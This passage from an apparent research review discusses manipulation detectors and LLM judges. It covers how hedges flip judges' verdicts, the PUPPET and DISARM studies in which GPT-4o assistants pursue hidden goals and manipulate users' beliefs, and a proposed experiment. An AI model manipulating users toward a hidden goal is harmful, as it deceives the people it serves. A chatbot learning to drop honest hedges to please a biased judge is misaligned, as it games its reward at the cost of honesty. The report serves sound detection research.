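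ExTax does have one practical advantage, which is that it shows emotion as a separate feature. A reviewer can see that a flagged text scored high on anger and low on everything else, and treat the flag with suspicion. The features don't fully explain a flag, because the detector also uses the text directly, and Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether fact-checkers find them useful. But a similar design could suit a classifier with separate outputs for false claims and for pressure, where only the pressure output would need the emotional features.

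### Hedges and confident wording

The evidence on certainty comes from tests of language models that judge whether answers are correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a benchmark of 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added a confident phrase such as "I am confident that" to one copy of each answer and a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" to another. People then checked and corrected the edited copies. The judge saw the question, the answer and a reference answer, so it had enough information to assess correctness without the added phrase.

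The table shows how often two judges gave the right verdict on 844 correct and 156 incorrect answers from GPT-4. The last column gives the flip rate for the hedge.

| Judge | Answers | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Hedge | Verdicts changed by hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Correct | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Incorrect | 46.8% | 61.6% | 87.2% | 40.4% |
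| Llama-3-70B | Correct | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | Incorrect | 67.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% | 13.5% |

Hedges made the smaller judge reject more answers, both correct and incorrect. Its accuracy on the incorrect answers rose sharply only because rejecting them is right. Over all 1,000 answers, its accuracy fell from about 87% to 54%. Confident phrases also made it reject more answers, though the increase was much smaller, so it did not simply accept whatever sounded certain.

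The larger judge was much steadier, but the last row shows why flip rates are worth reporting alongside accuracy. Its accuracy on incorrect answers rose by 8.3 percentage points, and 13.5% of its verdicts changed. Most changes corrected a mistake, but 2.6% of its verdicts went from right to wrong.

All five judges in the study, including GPT-4o, were sensitive to such phrases, though larger models were generally less sensitive. In another test, judges compared answers from a stronger and a weaker model. After hedges were added to the stronger model's answers, more than 30% of the judges' preferences switched to the weaker model. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

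Human judges in the same study based their verdicts on correctness, not on the added phrases, whereas Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. The difference in tasks may explain this, since matching a short answer to a reference is easier than finding errors in longer texts. Annotators who can see the airline's actual offers might likewise be less swayed by a confident claim about the voucher.

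In cases such as "I'm not sure, but the refund is 420 dollars", the hedge leaves the stated amount unchanged, so a judge of correctness should ignore it. Judging manipulation is harder, because a hedge can be honest caution or a way of making a good option sound risky. The benchmark shows that a judge can react to hedges even when it has the facts, but it doesn't show in which direction they would push a manipulation judge. If a developer used a judge with this bias to score a chatbot's answers during training, the chatbot would learn to drop its honest hedges.

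### Detector scores and changes in belief

A detector can be judged against labels or by whether the text it flags changes what people believe. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. Some versions of the assistant had a hidden goal, which could be harmful or helpful to the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. The resulting dataset is called PUPPET.

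The researchers then used GPT-4o as a judge, with prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion, and correlated its verdicts with how much each person's belief changed. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What the judge assessed | Correlation with size of belief change |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, with MentalManip's prompt | −0.022 |
| Manipulation, with a prompt designed for courtroom dialogue | 0.039 |
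| Truthfulness, from 1 to 5 | 0.004 |
| Use of any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |

Only the persuasiveness rating had a statistically significant relationship with belief change, and that relationship was weak. Shen and colleagues say this doesn't mean the other prompts are bad at their own tasks. Manipulation can fail, and honest advice can change someone's mind. If 100 manipulative conversations and 100 honest ones moved beliefs by the same average of 15 points, a detector could label all 200 correctly and its labels would still have zero correlation with belief change.

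Language models did better when asked to predict the new belief rating directly. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.46 for GPT-4o and between 0.38 and 0.44 for three other models. This comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because they were predicting the direction of the change as well as its size, and they knew the person's first rating. Someone who starts at 95 can hardly move up, so part of the correlation may come from the starting point rather than the conversation. GPT-4o's predictions were still off by 14 points on average.

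PUPPET could help answer whether emotional or confident wording changes beliefs more than calm wording, but its main analyses compare conversations by hidden goal and personalization, not by tone. A correlation between tone and belief change would be hard to interpret, because an assistant may become more emphatic when a user resists. Emphatic replies would then be correlated with small changes in belief even if they were effective. Measuring the effect of tone would require an experiment that assigns it at random.

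An accurate detector might protect users from much of a manipulative assistant's influence. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that marks manipulative replies, highlights the relevant words and explains the tactic and the hidden goal. All 488 participants talked to an assistant with a harmful hidden goal, and about half of them had the interface. Participants with the interface moved 3.3 points toward the assistant's goal on the 100-point scale, 78% less than the 15.3 points for those without it.

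However, the interface did not have to detect anything, because the assistant chose its tactic and hidden goal, if any, before each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried using a language model to infer the tactics from the text. Two of the researchers labeled 100 replies for comparison. Their agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.352 to 0.486, while the model's agreement with them ranged from 0.010 to 0.106, barely better than chance. Smith and colleagues abandoned the classifier and describe building a reliable one as an open problem.

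Low agreement with two people who often disagree doesn't prove that the classifier was wrong every time. The assistant's plans could have served as a third standard, though an imperfect one, since an assistant can plan to flatter and then write a reply without flattery. It is also unclear whether tone contributed to the classifier's failure.

The 78% reduction is weak evidence of what a fallible detector would achieve, because every assistant in the experiment was manipulative and so no warning was a false alarm. With an honest assistant, the same warnings might have led people to reject good advice. Participants also saw a general notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the detailed explanations.

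In a preliminary round with 12 people, the assistant's manipulation was often so blatant that participants recognized it themselves and had little use for the interface. The researchers made it subtler for the main study. People need the most help with subtle manipulation, but the detectors in Modzelewski and colleagues' tests were most likely to miss subtle persuasion.

### The missing experiment

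The experiments on remedies used labels other than manipulation, and these tests of manipulation detectors did not try the remedies. An experiment that combined the two would need messages whose content stays fixed while the tone changes, labels that don't depend on how annotators react to tone, and test messages from writers the classifier has never encountered. It could work as follows:

1. **Create the messages.** Researchers give an assistant a set of facts, such as the airline's offers. In half of the conversations it also gets a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate the customer. The instruction provides a first label based on intent.
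2. **Check the labels.** Annotators who know the facts and the instructions confirm that each message does what its label says. An assistant with a hidden goal can still give an honest answer, and one without a goal can mislead by accident.
3. **Write tone pairs.** Two language models write a heated and a calm version of every message, and varied levels of certainty where this doesn't change the claim. New annotators label each version without seeing the other.
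4. **Sort the pairs.** Pairs whose label stays the same go into one set. Pairs whose label changes, such as an angry rebuke and its polite version, go into another.
5. **Train the classifiers.** The training data links heat to manipulation in 80% of cases. One classifier gets ordinary training and the others each get one remedy. A further classifier trains on same-tone paraphrases, to show how much of any gain comes from extra text.
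6. **Test with unfamiliar writers.** A third language model and some human writers produce the test pairs, and the link between tone and label is reversed.

When labels are based on intent, the conditional penalty is the right version of Veitch and colleagues' method. To test content-focused labeling, the researchers would have to replace the training labels with labels from two groups of annotators, one given ordinary instructions and the other given the detailed protocol. They would keep the intent-based labels in the test set so they could compare which group came closer to them.

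The two sets of pairs need separate scores. On the stable pairs, the flip rate should be close to zero and worst-group accuracy should be high. On the pairs whose label changes, the classifier's verdict should change too. A classifier that ignored tone completely would have a flip rate of zero on the stable pairs but get exactly one message wrong in every pair whose label changes. Reporting only the stable-pair scores would hide those errors.

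Like comparisons between annotators, the flip rate needs a baseline, which is how often two calm versions of the same message get different verdicts. If a remedy lowers the flip rate on messages from the two language models that wrote the training pairs but not on messages from the new writers, the classifier has learned to ignore those models' habits rather than tone in general.

An experiment with 500 stable test pairs would be large enough to tell a flip rate of 20% from one of 10%, but not 12% from 10%. The standard error at a 20% flip rate is about 1.8 percentage points. The human checks would take the most time. If three annotators each judged both versions of 500 messages, the stable test pairs alone would require 3,000 judgments, and the annotators would have to read the facts behind every one.
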